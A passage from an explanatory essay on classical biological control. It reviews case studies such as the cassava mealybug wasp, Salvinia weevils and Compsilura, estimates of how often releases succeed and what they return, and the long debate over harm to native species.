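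Across large areas, mealybug numbers fell about tenfold, usually within two to four years. Control was unsatisfactory in 5% of fields, all of them on sandy soil without mulch. Mulching solved the problem by strengthening the plants and giving the wasps better shelter. The mealybug still had short local peaks, which led people to claim that biological control had broken down, but surveys up to 15 years after release found no lasting resurgence. In Malawi, an outbreak occurred in each new area the mealybug reached, then subsided after the wasps arrived. Good weather or a new crop variety would be unlikely to coincide with the wasps' arrival in area after area, so this repeated pattern is strong evidence that the wasps were responsible.

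Neuenschwander reports that the wasp did not attack native African mealybugs, though researchers checked this only after the release. The wasp did indirectly affect native predators, and the parasitoids that attack other parasitoids, because they had begun to live on the abundant new pest and lost this food when it became scarce.

The mealybug reached Thailand in 2008, when entomologists already knew which wasp to use against it. They brought 500 of the wasps from Benin in 2009, bred them and released them across the country, some from aeroplanes. *Continental-scale suppression of an invasive pest by a host-specific parasitoid* (Wyckhuys, Wongtiem and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 601 fields from Myanmar to Indonesia between 2014 and 2017. The mealybug was in 37% of the mainland fields and in all 52 Indonesian ones, but on average it infested only about 8% of the plants' growing tips.

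The researchers could not tell from low mealybug numbers alone what was keeping them low, so they also ran a cage trial in Thailand. They put ten adult mealybugs on each group of four cassava plants and harvested the roots eight months later. Some groups were in closed mesh cages that kept out all natural enemies, some were in open-sided cages that gave similar shade and shelter but let enemies in, and the rest had no cage. Based on the whole study, Wyckhuys and colleagues estimated that yields recovered by up to 10 tonnes per hectare. Closed cages also keep out ladybirds, so the trial measured the combined effect of the wasp and local predators.

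The wasp may also have saved forest. *Biological control of an agricultural pest protects tropical forests* reports that Thai yields fell by 18% in 2009–2010, cassava prices rose, and farmers in neighbouring countries expanded their plantings from 713,000 hectares to more than a million. Satellite images showed forest clearance accelerating where cassava was expanding. After the wasp's release, clearance slowed by 31–95%, depending on the country. The timing is consistent with an effect of the wasp, but many factors besides the mealybug also affect prices and land clearing.

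The predatory mite *Typhlodromalus aripo*, released successfully in Africa against the cassava green mite, has a broader diet than the wasp and also attacks other plant-eating mites. It shelters by day among the hairs at the tip of the plant and moves down at night to hunt. It is less voracious than other predatory mites, but Neuenschwander attributes its success partly to its ability to survive on pollen and plant secretions. Native predatory mites lost prey in the cassava fields but survived outside them.

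### Two floating weeds

*Salvinia molesta* is a floating fern from south-eastern Brazil that can double its mass within days and cover a lake in a thick mat. Botanists first mistook it for a related fern, so in the 1960s entomologists collected insects from the wrong plant, and those insects did little to control it. In 1978 Australian researchers found the weed's native range and collected a small weevil there, *Cyrtobagous salviniae*. Its adults eat the buds and its larvae tunnel through the stems until the mat sinks. The researchers released it on Lake Moondarra in Queensland in 1980, and it destroyed most of the fern there in little more than a year.

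The weevil later cleared the fern *Salvinia* from many other tropical waters, including lagoons along the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea. In some lagoons it multiplied only after researchers fertilised the fern, which had contained too little nitrogen to support it. The weevil posed little risk to native plants in Australia because it lives on *Salvinia*, a genus with no native species there. It is less reliable in Kakadu National Park, where yearly floods reduce weevil numbers and the fern sometimes escapes control.

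Water hyacinth, another South American plant, blocks boats and fishing grounds in much of Africa. Researchers released two species of weevil in Benin between 1991 and 1993, and the weed's cover fell by half in about ten years. On Lake Victoria it fell much faster, to about 5%. The weevils did worse in cold places and in nutrient-rich water. Economists used 1999 interviews with 365 people in 24 Beninese villages to estimate that the weed had been costing 200,000 people $84 million a year, and that its partial control was worth $30 million a year.

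Entomologists had tested the weevils' diet in advance. Only one native African plant was closely related to water hyacinth, and its structure did not suit the weevils. The indirect effects were larger. Oxygen returned to the open water, but young fish lost their hiding places, so people disagreed about whether they had benefited. Neuenschwander holds that choosing between such interests is a political decision that should be made before the release. Several regional congresses agreed to classify the plant as a weed.

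### Two native trees

In Hawaii, entomologists used the same method to protect the wiliwili, a native tree of the islands' endangered dry forest. In 2005 a foreign gall wasp began laying eggs in the tree's new shoots. The shoots swelled into galls, and trees lost their leaves and died. Conservationists stored seed in case the species disappeared. In 2008 state researchers released another wasp species from the gall wasp's African homeland. It lays its eggs beside the gall wasp's larvae, and its young eat them.

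Mark Wright, an insect ecologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark that the tree might now be extinct if nobody had acted. This is an expert's judgement, but people at the time feared extinction enough to store seed. In the early 1990s, a sap-sucking scale insect posed a similar danger to the gumwood, a tree that grows wild only on the South Atlantic island of St Helena. Entomologists released a ladybird there in 1993, and the scale declined before it had killed most of the remaining trees.

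### A wasp among the apples

The brown marmorated stink bug, an east Asian insect that damages many kinds of fruit, reached the apple-growing province of Trentino in northern Italy in 2016. It breeds largely in woodland and moves into orchards from there, so spraying orchards does not reach most of its breeding sites. The samurai wasp, *Trissolcus japonicus*, develops inside the stink bug's eggs. Researchers in the United States, Europe and New Zealand had tested in quarantine which native stink bugs the wasp would attack. In 2020, after a risk assessment, an Italian ministry authorised its release.

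Ioriatti, Mazzoni and colleagues (2025) describe four years of releases at 53 sites in *Classical biological control of the brown marmorated stink bug*. The sites were chosen because they received little or no insecticide. At each site, staff released 300 female wasps over a season and searched the surrounding plants for eggs. Parasitoids of all kinds attacked 18.3% of the stink bug's eggs in 2020 and 50.6% in 2023, while the share of eggs that hatched fell from 61.6% to 29%.

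By 2023 staff were monitoring only 26 sites and had already found the samurai wasp at 21 of them, so the final figures probably overstate its success across all the release sites. But attacks had increased even by 2022, when staff were monitoring 48 sites and the wasp attacked 24.9% of the eggs, up from 7.9% in 2020.

Damage to apples fell in all five areas analysed, and insecticide treatments against the stink bug fell from 1.32 to 0.57 per hectare between 2020 and 2023. But Ioriatti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the drop in damage to the wasp alone. The wasp flies so well that they could not keep a comparison area free of it. Growers were also getting better at timing their sprays, and the stink bug stays longer in the woods in wet summers.

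The native parasitoid *Anastatus bifasciatus* attacked 7.8% of the foreign stink bug's eggs in 2020, 2.6% in 2022 and 6.1% in 2023. The parasitoid has many other hosts, so the lower rates after 2020 do not mean that its population shrank. The published results do not include a rate of attack on native stink bugs in the field.

### How many releases work

Several catalogues of past introductions allow a rough estimate of how often releases succeed. BIOCAT, a database kept by CABI, covers insects released against insect pests. The percentages below are shares of everything released, including control agents that never established.

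| Record | Released | Established | Reduced the target | Strong control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOCAT, worldwide to 2010 | 6,158 introductions | 33% | – | 10% |
| Europe, North Africa and the Middle East to 2010 (Seehausen and colleagues) | 780 introductions | 32% | 18% | 11% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (van Lenteren and Bueno) | 387 species | 33% | 15% | – |
| Weeds, worldwide to 2012 (Schwarzländer and colleagues) | 1,555 releases | 63% | 32% | 14% |

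The European figures come from *Classical biological control against insect pests* (Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues, 2021), where "strong control" means that growers needed no other method. The worldwide figure also includes cases where growers needed another method occasionally or in a few places. The first three rows all use BIOCAT data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In *Biological control of weeds*, Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018) analysed a catalogue covering 468 species of control agent. Of 982 established releases, 42 were too recent to judge. Of the other 940, 503 did at least medium damage to the weed, or damage that varied from place to place. These included 225 that did heavy damage, largely or wholly removing the need for other control. Some weeds are much more vulnerable than others. All 25 targeted cactus species came under some control, compared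 with 27 of 44 in the daisy family.

The success rate is higher when analysts count pests instead of introductions. BIOCAT lists 588 target species, and 172 of them (29%) came under satisfactory control somewhere. Each pest was the target of about ten introductions on average. If each introduction had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, about 65% of pests (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would have been controlled. The real share is much lower because successes cluster. Entomologists took effective agents, such as the vedalia beetle, to one country after another, while most other pests never received an effective agent.

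Reported success rates depend on how success is defined as well as on the data. Schwarzländer and colleagues report that 65.7% of target weeds are under some control, but they count a weed if one release in one country did medium or variable damage. They note that an earlier analysis of the catalogue's previous edition found 39.2%. ISAC (2016), a paper from a US advisory committee on invasive species, cites a success rate of 27% for programmes against invasive plants.

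Success rates for insects also differ between sources. In BIOCAT, 45% of the species established in Latin America are recorded as having reduced a pest, compared with 88% of the established foreign parasitoids in country-by-country accounts from the region. Van Lenteren and Bueno suggest that the difference is partly because BIOCAT uses quantitative data while most of the country accounts do not. There are probably errors that raise the rates and errors that lower them, since people are more likely to publish successes than failures, but the catalogues usually count an unknown outcome as a failure.

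Many control agents failed because of how people chose, shipped or released them. Until the 1980s, practitioners often released whatever they could get in the hope that something would work. Insects died on long sea voyages or in customs, and staff released too few of them or did so when the pest was at the wrong stage of life. Climate may explain about a third of the failures against insects and their relatives, according to a study that Seehausen and colleagues cite. Their own analysis found that repeated introductions raised the chance of success and that sap-sucking pests were easier to control. Predators established less often than parasitoids. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* also reports higher success against pests of woody plants, which may give a control agent a more stable habitat than an annual crop.

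Biological control agents have become more likely to establish after release. In Latin America, 37.7% of introductions before 1980 led to establishment, compared with 51.2% of later ones. Van Lenteren and Bueno credit the studies that regulators began to require before release. Those requirements also reduced the number of introductions, from 595 in the earlier period to 164 in the later one, so the rate may have risen simply because practitioners dropped their weakest candidates.

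### Adding up benefits and costs

The cassava programme has one of the best-known economic estimates in the field. Economists calculated the value of the cassava saved in 27 African countries over 40 years, and Neuenschwander gives the total as $9 billion to $20 billion, or 170 to 430 times the cost. Because this is the return on a successful programme, a government deciding whether to fund another needs an average that includes the failures.

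In *The Highs and the Lows*, Fowler, Groenteman and Paynter calculated such an average for New Zealand, which has released 69 species of control agent against 28 weeds since the 1920s. They counted benefits from only six programmes, because independent reviews found the others ineffective or too recent to judge. For each of the six, they estimated what the weed would cost each year without biological control and subtracted what it costs now. They estimated the cost of every programme, including the failures, by pricing the recorded work at modern rates and adjusting for inflation.

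Money spent in 1930 and money saved in 2022 are not directly comparable, so economists convert both to a single year's value. If *Bₜ* is the benefit in year *t* and *Cₜ* is the cost, the ratio at New Zealand's rate of 4% a year is

Σ *Bₜ* × 1.04^(2022 − *t*) ÷ Σ *Cₜ* × 1.04^(2022 − *t*).

A dollar spent in 1930 counts as about $37 in 2022, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. This favours programmes that pay off quickly.

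| Weed | Yearly benefit, 2022 (NZ$ million) |
|---|---|
| Ragwort | 41.2 |
| Nodding thistle | 28.0 |
| St John's wort | 15.5 |
| Alligator weed | 0.61 |
| Mistflower | 0.14 |
| Heather | 0.12 |

Adding these benefits together may count some pasture twice, because nodding thistle (also called musk thistle) may have invaded dry pastures only after control agents had removed the St John's wort. Fowler and colleagues had no data on this, so they repeated the calculation with all, half and none of the thistle benefit. The overall return was between 52 and 73 dollars for each dollar spent, which is far below the 6,254 to 1 for St John's wort alone but still very good. A similar Australian estimate was 23 to 1.

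Almost all of that return came from farm weeds, for which the ratio was 155 to 1. For weeds of natural areas it was 0.88 to 1, a small loss. Fowler and colleagues think the difference arises because some benefits are easier to price than others. They valued the control of heather in native ecosystems at what people had spent fighting it, which was little because they had largely given up. Suppressing heather completely by other means would have cost an estimated NZ$1.77 million a year, about fifteen times the figure in the table, but nobody was going to spend that much.

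Lee, McDermott and Fernandez (2024), in *Using economics to inform and evaluate biological control programs*, explain that economists can also value things that have no market price by surveying people about what they would pay or by using values from studies of similar places. Both methods introduce their own errors. Lee and colleagues also note that few economists have worked on biological control and that poor records of where and when people released control agents make evaluation difficult. The New Zealand ratio also omits any damage to native species, because it counts only the money spent on the programmes as a cost.

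### How strong is the evidence?

Economic estimates depend on the assumption that the control agent caused the weed's decline. In *Risks and Rewards* (2019), Havens, Jolls and colleagues reviewed the studies meant to show this. Havens had earlier measured weevil damage to Pitcher's thistle. They found that most of the studies had too little data or a design that could not properly assess the agent's effect on the weed. They judged that an earlier synthesis had overstated the case for effectiveness, and Suckling and Sforza the case for safety.

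In the Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, Havens says that fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers "were both adequately designed to detect declines in the weeds" and found a measurable effect. The 3% excludes both well-designed studies that found no effect and poorly designed studies of releases that worked, so it does not show that 97% of releases failed or that 97% of studies were poorly designed. The garden also says in its summary that insects often leave the weed undamaged and attack beneficial plants instead, but the 3% figure does not support that claim.

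Five practitioners replied in the same journal that year in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)* (Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the review had ignored the economic studies, some of which found returns of thousands to one. They also disagreed that a control agent succeeds only if the weed population declines. In South Africa, people clear invasive trees while seed-eating insects limit regrowth. This combination works, although the insects alone might not reduce the tree population.

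Their third objection was to the exclusion of every study without comparison sites. Detailed counts of marked plants usually cover one or a few places, while monitoring a large region for more than ten years can reveal changes that a small experiment would miss. In one of their examples, a model of *Salvinia* in Kakadu, the fern switches between being suppressed and escaping, so a short trial there might find complete success or complete failure, depending on the year.

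The objections about scale and partial control are reasonable. The economic argument is weaker, because its benefit-cost ratios assume that the released insect caused the pest's decline and so cannot show that it did. The New Zealand and African savings both depend on this assumption, though cage trials and repeated declines in many countries support it for the cassava programme. Most programmes have much less evidence. George Heimpel told Undark that it is easier to get money for a species while it is still a pest, so funds for monitoring tend to disappear once control succeeds.

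*Weighing the unknowns* found 17 studies of how well control agents work against musk thistle, but the results varied widely. *Rhinocyllus conicus* reduced seed production the most, and only the rosette weevil, *Trichosirocalus horridus*, reduced the thistle's growth and survival. Nobody had measured the combined effect of the rosette weevil and the thistle's third control agent, a gall fly, in the field.

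## 1983 to 2006: the case that biological control was not safe

In 1974, the year French Polynesia released the rosy wolfsnail on Tahiti, Paul DeBach wrote in his textbook that "no adverse effects on the ecosystem occur from biological control". Many practitioners agreed, and according to Undark, people promoted the method for most of the twentieth century as a risk-free alternative to pesticides. Francis Howarth, an entomologist at the Bishop Museum in Honolulu, attacked that belief in 1983. The dispute that followed lasted more than twenty years and was often bad-tempered, partly because neither side had many measurements.

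### The critics' case

Hawaii has many species that live nowhere else, about a quarter of all the endangered species in the United States, and more released control agents than almost anywhere else. Howarth (1983), in *Classical biocontrol*, argued that it was misleading to call biological control non-polluting. Parasitoids imported to protect Hawaiian crops also killed native caterpillars. Native *Odynerus* wasps, which prey on caterpillars, became rare or perhaps extinct. Hawaii's insect-eating birds also lost food, and Howarth considered the decline of native insects one of the main reasons for the birds' decline. Each step in this argument was plausible, but rats, disease and forest clearance were also killing the birds, and nobody had counted the caterpillars before the parasitoids arrived.

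Practitioners could answer that hardly anyone had recorded such harm. Howarth replied in a 1991 review that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a phrase that both sides went on to repeat. The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling then searched the literature. In *How Risky Is Biological-Control* (1996), they agreed that there were few documented cases of damage compared with the number of releases, but denied that this was evidence of safety. In *Risks of Species Introduced for Biological-Control* (1996), they added that some of the known problems were recent, and that monitoring was so limited that the known cases might be a small fraction of the total.

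A little arithmetic shows why a short list of harms proves so little. Suppose that a fraction *h* of 1,000 releases harmed a native population, and that the chance of anyone noticing was *d*. The expected number of recorded cases is

1,000 × *h* × *d*.

Ten records of harm would be equally consistent with 1% of releases doing harm and observers catching every case, or with 20% doing harm and observers catching one case in twenty. Simberloff and Stiling had good reason to think observers caught few of the harmful cases. Ecologists found the damage done by the thistle weevils by luck, for example. But a low detection rate does not show that harm was common, only that the short list of records cannot show how common it was.

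The critics also worried about what happens after a mistake. Louda and colleagues list the critics' concerns, including that introductions are irreversible, that control agents can spread out of farmland, and that an agent may evolve to use new hosts. Simberloff's later review, *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes*, adds that a warming climate may change which native species an established agent meets.

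If harm is hard to see and impossible to undo, it makes sense to demand evidence of safety first. A report that Simberloff co-wrote for the Ecological Society of America's *Issues in Ecology* recommended that quarantine law in general adopt a "guilty until proven innocent" approach to foreign species.

Simberloff's talk subtitled "Will the Ecologists Ever Be Satisfied?", in *Risk Assessment for Biological Control Introductions*, lists four things ecologists want to know about a control agent: what it eats, whether its feeding lowers a population, what indirect effects follow, and whether any of the species involved will change its range. Researchers can largely determine an agent's diet in quarantine, but they can only estimate the rest, so a regulator who insisted on proof of all four would never approve anything.

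### The practitioners' replies

Some of the critics' examples turned out to be wrong. In 1985, Howarth and a colleague published a list of Hawaiian moths that they believed biological control had helped drive extinct. Messing and Wright (2006), in *Biological Control of Invasive Species*, pointed out that entomologists had since found some of these moths alive in abundant populations.

Another of Howarth's examples was the koa bug, a large native Hawaiian insect. A fly that entomologists released in the early 1960s against a foreign stink bug also lays its eggs on koa bugs. More than 17% of the koa bugs in museum collections from after the release carried fly eggs, but the samples were small and perhaps biased. Johnson and colleagues recorded what killed koa bugs at each stage of life in the field. In 2005 they reported that the fly could wipe out a local population but was a minor cause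 of death at many sites, so it was unlikely to have caused the koa bug's general decline alone.

Practitioners also objected that critics judged parasitoid wasps with narrow diets by the record of the mongoose. Messing and Wright observed that vertebrates and predatory snails did the worst damage, and claimed that most such releases were made before governments regulated biological control. That claim fits the myna bird, which a private individual brought to Hawaii in 1865, but not the wolfsnail, which Hawaii's own officials released in 1955. Snail biologists continued to argue the point, and Holland, Christensen and colleagues were still replying to Messing two years later in *Biocontrol in Hawaii* (2008).

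Hoddle's stronger argument was that a specialist has few links to native species that could sustain it once its target is scarce. He cited an analysis by Hawkins and colleagues of 68 life tables, which are records of what kills an insect population at each stage of life. In successful biological control, typically one introduced parasitoid suppressed one pest on one foreign plant, whereas native plant-eating insects usually had several enemies that each fed on several prey.

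Strong and Pemberton (2001), in *Food Webs, Risks of Alien Enemies and Reform of Biological Control*, used the same analysis to argue for caution. They noted that the simple food chains came mostly from cultivated land, and that agents leaving the field enter a more complex food web. Hoddle's interpretation shows what a successful agent usually looks like, but is much less informative about agents that failed or spread beyond the field.

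The third objection was that critics treated possible harm as actual harm. Hoddle collected cases in which field work had not borne out the suspected harm. Two wasps released against the cabbage white butterfly can attack the caterpillars of a native woodland butterfly in the north-eastern United States. Ecologists had suspected the wasps of reducing the native butterfly's numbers, but a 2003 study concluded that they did not threaten it. In New Zealand, biologists had assumed that another wasp had caused the decline of two native butterflies, until field studies found that it attacked them too rarely in native habitat to have much effect.

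Practitioners said that modern programmes no longer used generalists. Messing and Wright cited a review of Hawaiian introductions in which 22% of 243 control agents attacked something other than their target. The review found no reports of attacks on native species by agents approved between 1967 and 1988. This is encouraging, but attacks could have gone unreported if nobody looked for them.

The American campaign against the Russian wheat aphid was harder to reconcile with the claim. Between 1986 and 1993, programme staff introduced 29 new species of predators and parasitoids in 16 states. They bred and released more than 8.5 million animals, including over a million ladybirds of 12 species new to North America. They chose to release as many species as possible, as quickly as possible, rather than study them first. Strong and Pemberton found very little research on how these animals affected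 native species. Limited evidence suggested that the campaign had hardly reduced the aphid's numbers.

In *Biological control of invading species* (2000), Strong and Pemberton had already blamed part of this problem on American rules, which were based on old statutes meant to keep out agricultural pests and so gave native insects and snails especially little protection.

Thomas and Willis, in *Biocontrol*, argued that advocates were reluctant to admit that side effects could happen and that critics were reluctant to propose workable solutions. Both criticisms seem fair for the 1990s. Critics were right that nobody had shown biological control to be safe, but practitioners were also right that a list of suspected harms was a poor guide to which releases had done damage. Settling individual cases took field work, and two studies published in 2000 and 2001 changed the argument more than any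 review had.

### Five hundred caterpillars

The gypsy moth, now called the spongy moth, reached a suburb of Boston from Europe in 1868, and its caterpillars stripped trees across New England. People scraped off its egg masses and sprayed arsenic, but the moth kept spreading. In 1905 the US Department of Agriculture began importing its natural enemies. One of them was *Compsilura concinnata*, a European fly whose larvae develop inside caterpillars and kill them. Entomologists began releasing it in 1906 and took it to other parts of the country over much of the century.

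The entomologists who released the fly Compsilura concinnata against the gypsy moth knew that it attacked many species. Some saw this as an advantage, because the fly could live on native caterpillars when gypsy moths were scarce. By the early 2000s, entomologists had reared it from at least 180 species. It has not prevented gypsy moth outbreaks, and in a ten-year study of wild populations it never parasitised more than 20% of the caterpillars.

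In *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata, an Introduced Generalist Tachinid, on Non-Target Species*, Elkinton and Boettner describe how they came to suspect the fly of reducing the numbers of giant silk moths. These moths, among the largest in North America, had become noticeably rarer in the north-east. The fly's first generation each year grows up in gypsy moths, but the next two or three need other caterpillars. Silk moth caterpillars are still feeding in late summer, when most others have gone. Gypsy moths might therefore support a large number of flies that go on to attack silk moths, an effect called apparent competition.

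To test the idea, Boettner, Elkinton and a colleague put 500 newly hatched caterpillars of the cecropia moth on 100 black cherry trees in a Massachusetts forest, five to a tree. None of the caterpillars lived longer than 40 days, and they need about 60 to reach the pupal stage.

The team could count how many of those 500 caterpillars survived, but could not tell what had killed the missing ones. So they also put out three batches of 100 laboratory-raised caterpillars, one for each of the first three growth stages. They collected each batch after about a week and reared the caterpillars indoors to see what came out of them.

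| Growth stage | Put out | Recovered | Recovered caterpillars killed by the fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 54 | 13% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 27.5% |
| Third | 100 | 40 | 70% |

A caterpillar has to survive all three stages, so the survival rates multiply:

1 − (0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30) ≈ 0.81.

The fly would therefore kill about 81% of the caterpillars before the fourth stage. The team could not test the last two stages because a disease in the laboratory colony left them without caterpillars. Later work found even higher rates of attack in those stages, so the total share killed was probably higher.

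The team also examined two other silk moths. They placed promethea moth caterpillars outdoors, and the fly had parasitised 67% of the 117 they recovered after six or eight days. They also collected 50 caterpillars of a buck moth that Massachusetts lists as threatened, and 36% contained the fly. The buck moth figure matters because it comes from wild caterpillars rather than ones the team had placed.

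Elkinton and Boettner conclude that no cecropia population could last long under the mortality they measured. The experiment supports that conditional claim well, but the published counts do not account for about 150 of the 300 caterpillars in the three batches. The team recovered only 134 and saw spiders and stink bugs take 17. If predators also ate the missing caterpillars, the fly was one of two large causes of death.

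The experiment could not show that the fly had caused the silk moths' decline, because nobody had measured the decline. The evidence that the moths declined is a comparison of what collectors wrote around 1900 with what they see now. Elkinton and Boettner argued against the other explanations. Spraying with DDT never covered more than a small part of the forest, and the moths did not recover when it stopped. Street lights, which disrupt mating, spread across the whole country, but reports of a decline came only from the north-east. Forest cover had increased. These are good reasons to suspect the fly, though eliminating rival explanations is weaker evidence than counting moths with and without the fly.

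Density was another difficulty, since five caterpillars on one tree might attract more flies than a single one. A follow-up on Cape Cod with polyphemus moths compared trees carrying one caterpillar with trees carrying five. The single caterpillars did better, but the fly still attacked them at very high rates, and some batches were completely parasitised within a week. Like the mongoose, *Compsilura* can live on other prey, so it can keep attacking a species that has become rare.

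Results from elsewhere were mixed. In Virginia, Kellogg and colleagues found that *Compsilura* heavily attacked luna moths, but wasps that live inside other parasitoids had infested up to 47% of the flies, which may limit their numbers there. In 2007 Selfridge and colleagues reported less than 10% parasitism in buck moths on Cape Cod, far below the 36% in the earlier small sample. Promethea moths remain common in parts of New York where the fly attacks them less. *Compsilura* is probably a major reason for the loss of some silk moths in southern New England, but it is unlikely to explain every decline in the family.

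### A food web on Kauai

Laurie Henneman and Jane Memmott of the University of Bristol studied how far parasitoids had moved from farmland into native forest in Hawaii, where Howarth's argument had begun. They chose the Alakai Swamp on Kauai, a remote area of native plants at a higher elevation than the farmland. Over two years they collected 2,112 leaf-eating caterpillars, reared them, and identified every parasitoid that emerged. They then built a food web showing which plants each caterpillar ate and which parasitoids killed it, with counts for each link.

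Parasitoids had attacked about 10% of the caterpillars, or about 210. Of the parasitoids, 83% belonged to species introduced for biological control, 14% to species that had reached Hawaii by accident, and 3% to native species. Biological control agents had therefore parasitised about 175 caterpillars, roughly 8% of the sample.

Agents released against crop pests had colonised some of the least disturbed forest in Hawaii and accounted for most of the parasitism there. This was the first numerical support for a part of Howarth's case that practitioners had been able to dismiss as speculation.

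Henneman and Memmott's study did not settle whether native moths had declined. A population can often replace a loss of 8%. For a few species the rate was around 25%, which might be enough to reduce a population, but nobody had measured the growth rates of those moths. The study also had no earlier sample for comparison. If parasitoids had eliminated a moth species in 1920, its caterpillars would be missing from the food web, and the surviving species would look healthy. Native parasitoids' 3% share could mean that foreign parasitoids had pushed them out or that they had always been scarce in the swamp. Henneman and Memmott called their web a snapshot, although they had little doubt that the community had changed considerably.

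Practitioners also found support in the food web. Every control agent in it had been released before 1945, and Memmott told Scientific American that biological control "may be much safer today than in the past". A likely reason later agents were absent is their narrower diets. They had also had less time to reach the swamp. In Nebraska, the thistle weevil took more than twenty years to appear on the Platte thistles that Louda was studying. But an agent released in 1970 would have had thirty years by 2001, so time probably explains only part of the difference.

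### How flies on a weed fed mice

A specialist that never attacks a native plant or insect can still do harm through the food web. Strong and Pemberton describe several routes, including intra-guild predation, in which predators that share a prey also eat each other. For example, lacewing larvae suppress aphids on cotton very well when they are the only predator. Assassin bugs eat a few aphids but also eat lacewing larvae, so adding them leaves the cotton with more aphids.

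The best-measured case in biological control begins with two species of small fly, *Urophora affinis* and *Urophora quadrifasciata*. Entomologists released them in North America in the early 1970s against spotted and diffuse knapweed, which invade dry grassland in the West. The flies passed the usual test for safety, and after thirty years they still attacked only their targets. Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, traced what happened next:

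1. The flies lay their eggs in knapweed flower heads. The larvae form galls there, which reduces the number of seeds, and stay in the dead heads from September to June.
2. Knapweed makes fewer seeds but keeps spreading. The flies spread with it and become many times more numerous than they are in Europe.
3. Deer mice find the larvae. In places with abundant knapweed, fly larvae make up at least half of the mice's diet in most months and 85% in the hardest part of winter.
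4. More mice survive the winter.
5. Deer mice are the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can cause a deadly lung disease in people. More mice can mean more infected mice.

Steps 1 to 3 were well established, but step 4 was in dispute. A 2000 study by Pearson and others had found more mice where there were more flies. Hoddle objected that the mice might have moved to the food, and that critics were wrong to call this population growth. He wanted more than ten years of sampling, without killing the mice, at several widely separated sites.

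At each of eight sites in western Montana, Pearson and Callaway marked out three one-hectare grids, one with almost no knapweed and two with a lot. They set 100 live traps on every grid for four days each spring from 2001 to 2003. They tested the mice's blood for antibodies, which show that a mouse has been exposed to the virus. Their analysis covered 694 adults that had survived the winter.

A drought helped separate the effect of the flies from that of the weed. Few knapweed plants flowered in 2000, so fly larvae fell by 70% in the weedy grids, but knapweed cover stayed about the same in the following years. In the spring of 2001, weedy and clean grids had similar numbers of mice. In 2002 and 2003, after normal rain, the weedy grids had twice as many. The mice were evidently responding to the larvae rather than to the knapweed itself.

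Over the three years, there were more than three times as many mice with antibodies where knapweed was abundant, mostly because there were more mice. The proportion with antibodies also seemed higher, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.065).

The difference in infected mice was only just significant (P = 0.049), and knapweed was not randomly assigned to the grids. Pearson and Callaway also did not measure human illness. Their study suggests a higher risk to people who live or work where knapweed grows, but nobody has traced a case of the disease to the flies.

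### An agent that thrives while its target thrives

The knapweed flies stayed abundant because they did not reduce their target. In Montana, grids rich in knapweed usually held more than 200 larvae per half square metre, while grids with little knapweed held fewer than 25. If the flies had reduced the weed to the level of the grids with little knapweed, they would have been scarce and harmless, and the mice would have lost most of their winter food. Pearson and Callaway therefore argued that a control agent must not only have a narrow diet but also suppress its target enough to reduce its own numbers.

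Such agents are easy to mistake for a partial success because they establish, spread, and leave visible larvae in the seed heads. Of the 940 established releases that Schwarzländer and colleagues could judge in a worldwide weed catalogue, 437 did less than medium damage to the weed. Many of those agents are probably scarce and have little effect on other species. The abundant minority are the concern, but catalogues do not usually record abundance.

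In the 1990s, Australian researchers released a fly, *Mesoclanis polana*, against bitou bush, a South African shrub that smothers Australian coastal dunes. The fly's larvae eat the shrub's seeds and apparently nothing else. The fly became very common without controlling the shrub, and local parasitoids and predators of native seed-eating insects began to attack it too. This extra food can increase their numbers, and they then attack the native insects more heavily. The gypsy moth supports *Compsilura* in the same way.

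In 2008, Luísa Carvalheiro, Memmott and others reported a comparison of 17 food webs with different numbers of the fly. The webs with the most flies had fewer native seed-eating insects and fewer of their parasitoids, with local losses of up to 11 species. This is a correlation, and places with many flies may differ in other ways. Still, shared enemies were the most likely cause, and apparent competition predicts this pattern.

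Critics and practitioners could largely agree on a remedy, because both wanted control agents that worked. Strong and Pemberton said that importing many species in the hope that one would succeed was a kind of lottery. They asked programmes to weigh the evidence that an agent would work before releasing it, and to import as few species as possible. Hoddle called the disturbance of ecosystems by ineffective agents the critics' most important point.

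### When success removes a home

Tamarisk, also called saltcedar, seemed an ideal target. People had planted this Eurasian shrub in the American West to control erosion, and it displaced willows and cottonwoods along desert rivers. No member of its plant family is native to the Americas. Strong and Pemberton, among the sternest critics of careless releases, cited it in 2001 as a safe choice because an insect that ate only that family could not attack a native plant. Scientists released a leaf-eating beetle from Kazakhstan near rivers in six western states, and it stripped the shrubs.

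The southwestern willow flycatcher had by then lost much of its native nesting habitat and was building nests in tamarisk, which in many places was the only tree available to it. According to *Tamarisk beetle*, a critical account on Million Trees, a blog that opposes campaigns against foreign plants, the US Fish and Wildlife Service had counted tamarisk among the threats to the flycatcher when it listed the bird as endangered. High Country News reported that the beetles were eating their way south towards the flycatcher's nesting grounds.

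Here the harm would come from an effective agent, so the rule that a control agent should reduce its own numbers offers no protection. The outcome depends on how quickly other plants grow. If willows return within a few seasons, the flycatcher may benefit. If the riverbank is now too dry or too salty for willows, the bird loses its nest sites with no replacement. Managers can plant willows first, but the beetle flies between rivers and may arrive before they have done so. Some birds also eat the beetles, as Invasive Plants Western USA notes, which makes the net effect harder to predict.

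In June 2010 the US Department of Agriculture imposed a moratorium on its tamarisk beetle programme. The order applied to permit holders, but the beetles already living along the rivers kept breeding.

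## 1997 to 2026: counting how often releases do harm

Before 1997, critics and practitioners argued mostly from examples. From then on, reviewers went through the records and counted how many control agents had attacked other species. Their results range from well under 1% to 16% of control agents, mostly because they defined harm differently and divided by different totals.

### Seven counts

Hawkins and Marino (1997), in *The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids*, searched the host records of parasitoids introduced to North America to control beetles, moths, flies and other insects that have a pupal stage. They counted a parasitoid as having moved onto native insects if its records included at least one native species. They also tried to predict which parasitoids would do this from six biological and ecological variables, with almost no success.

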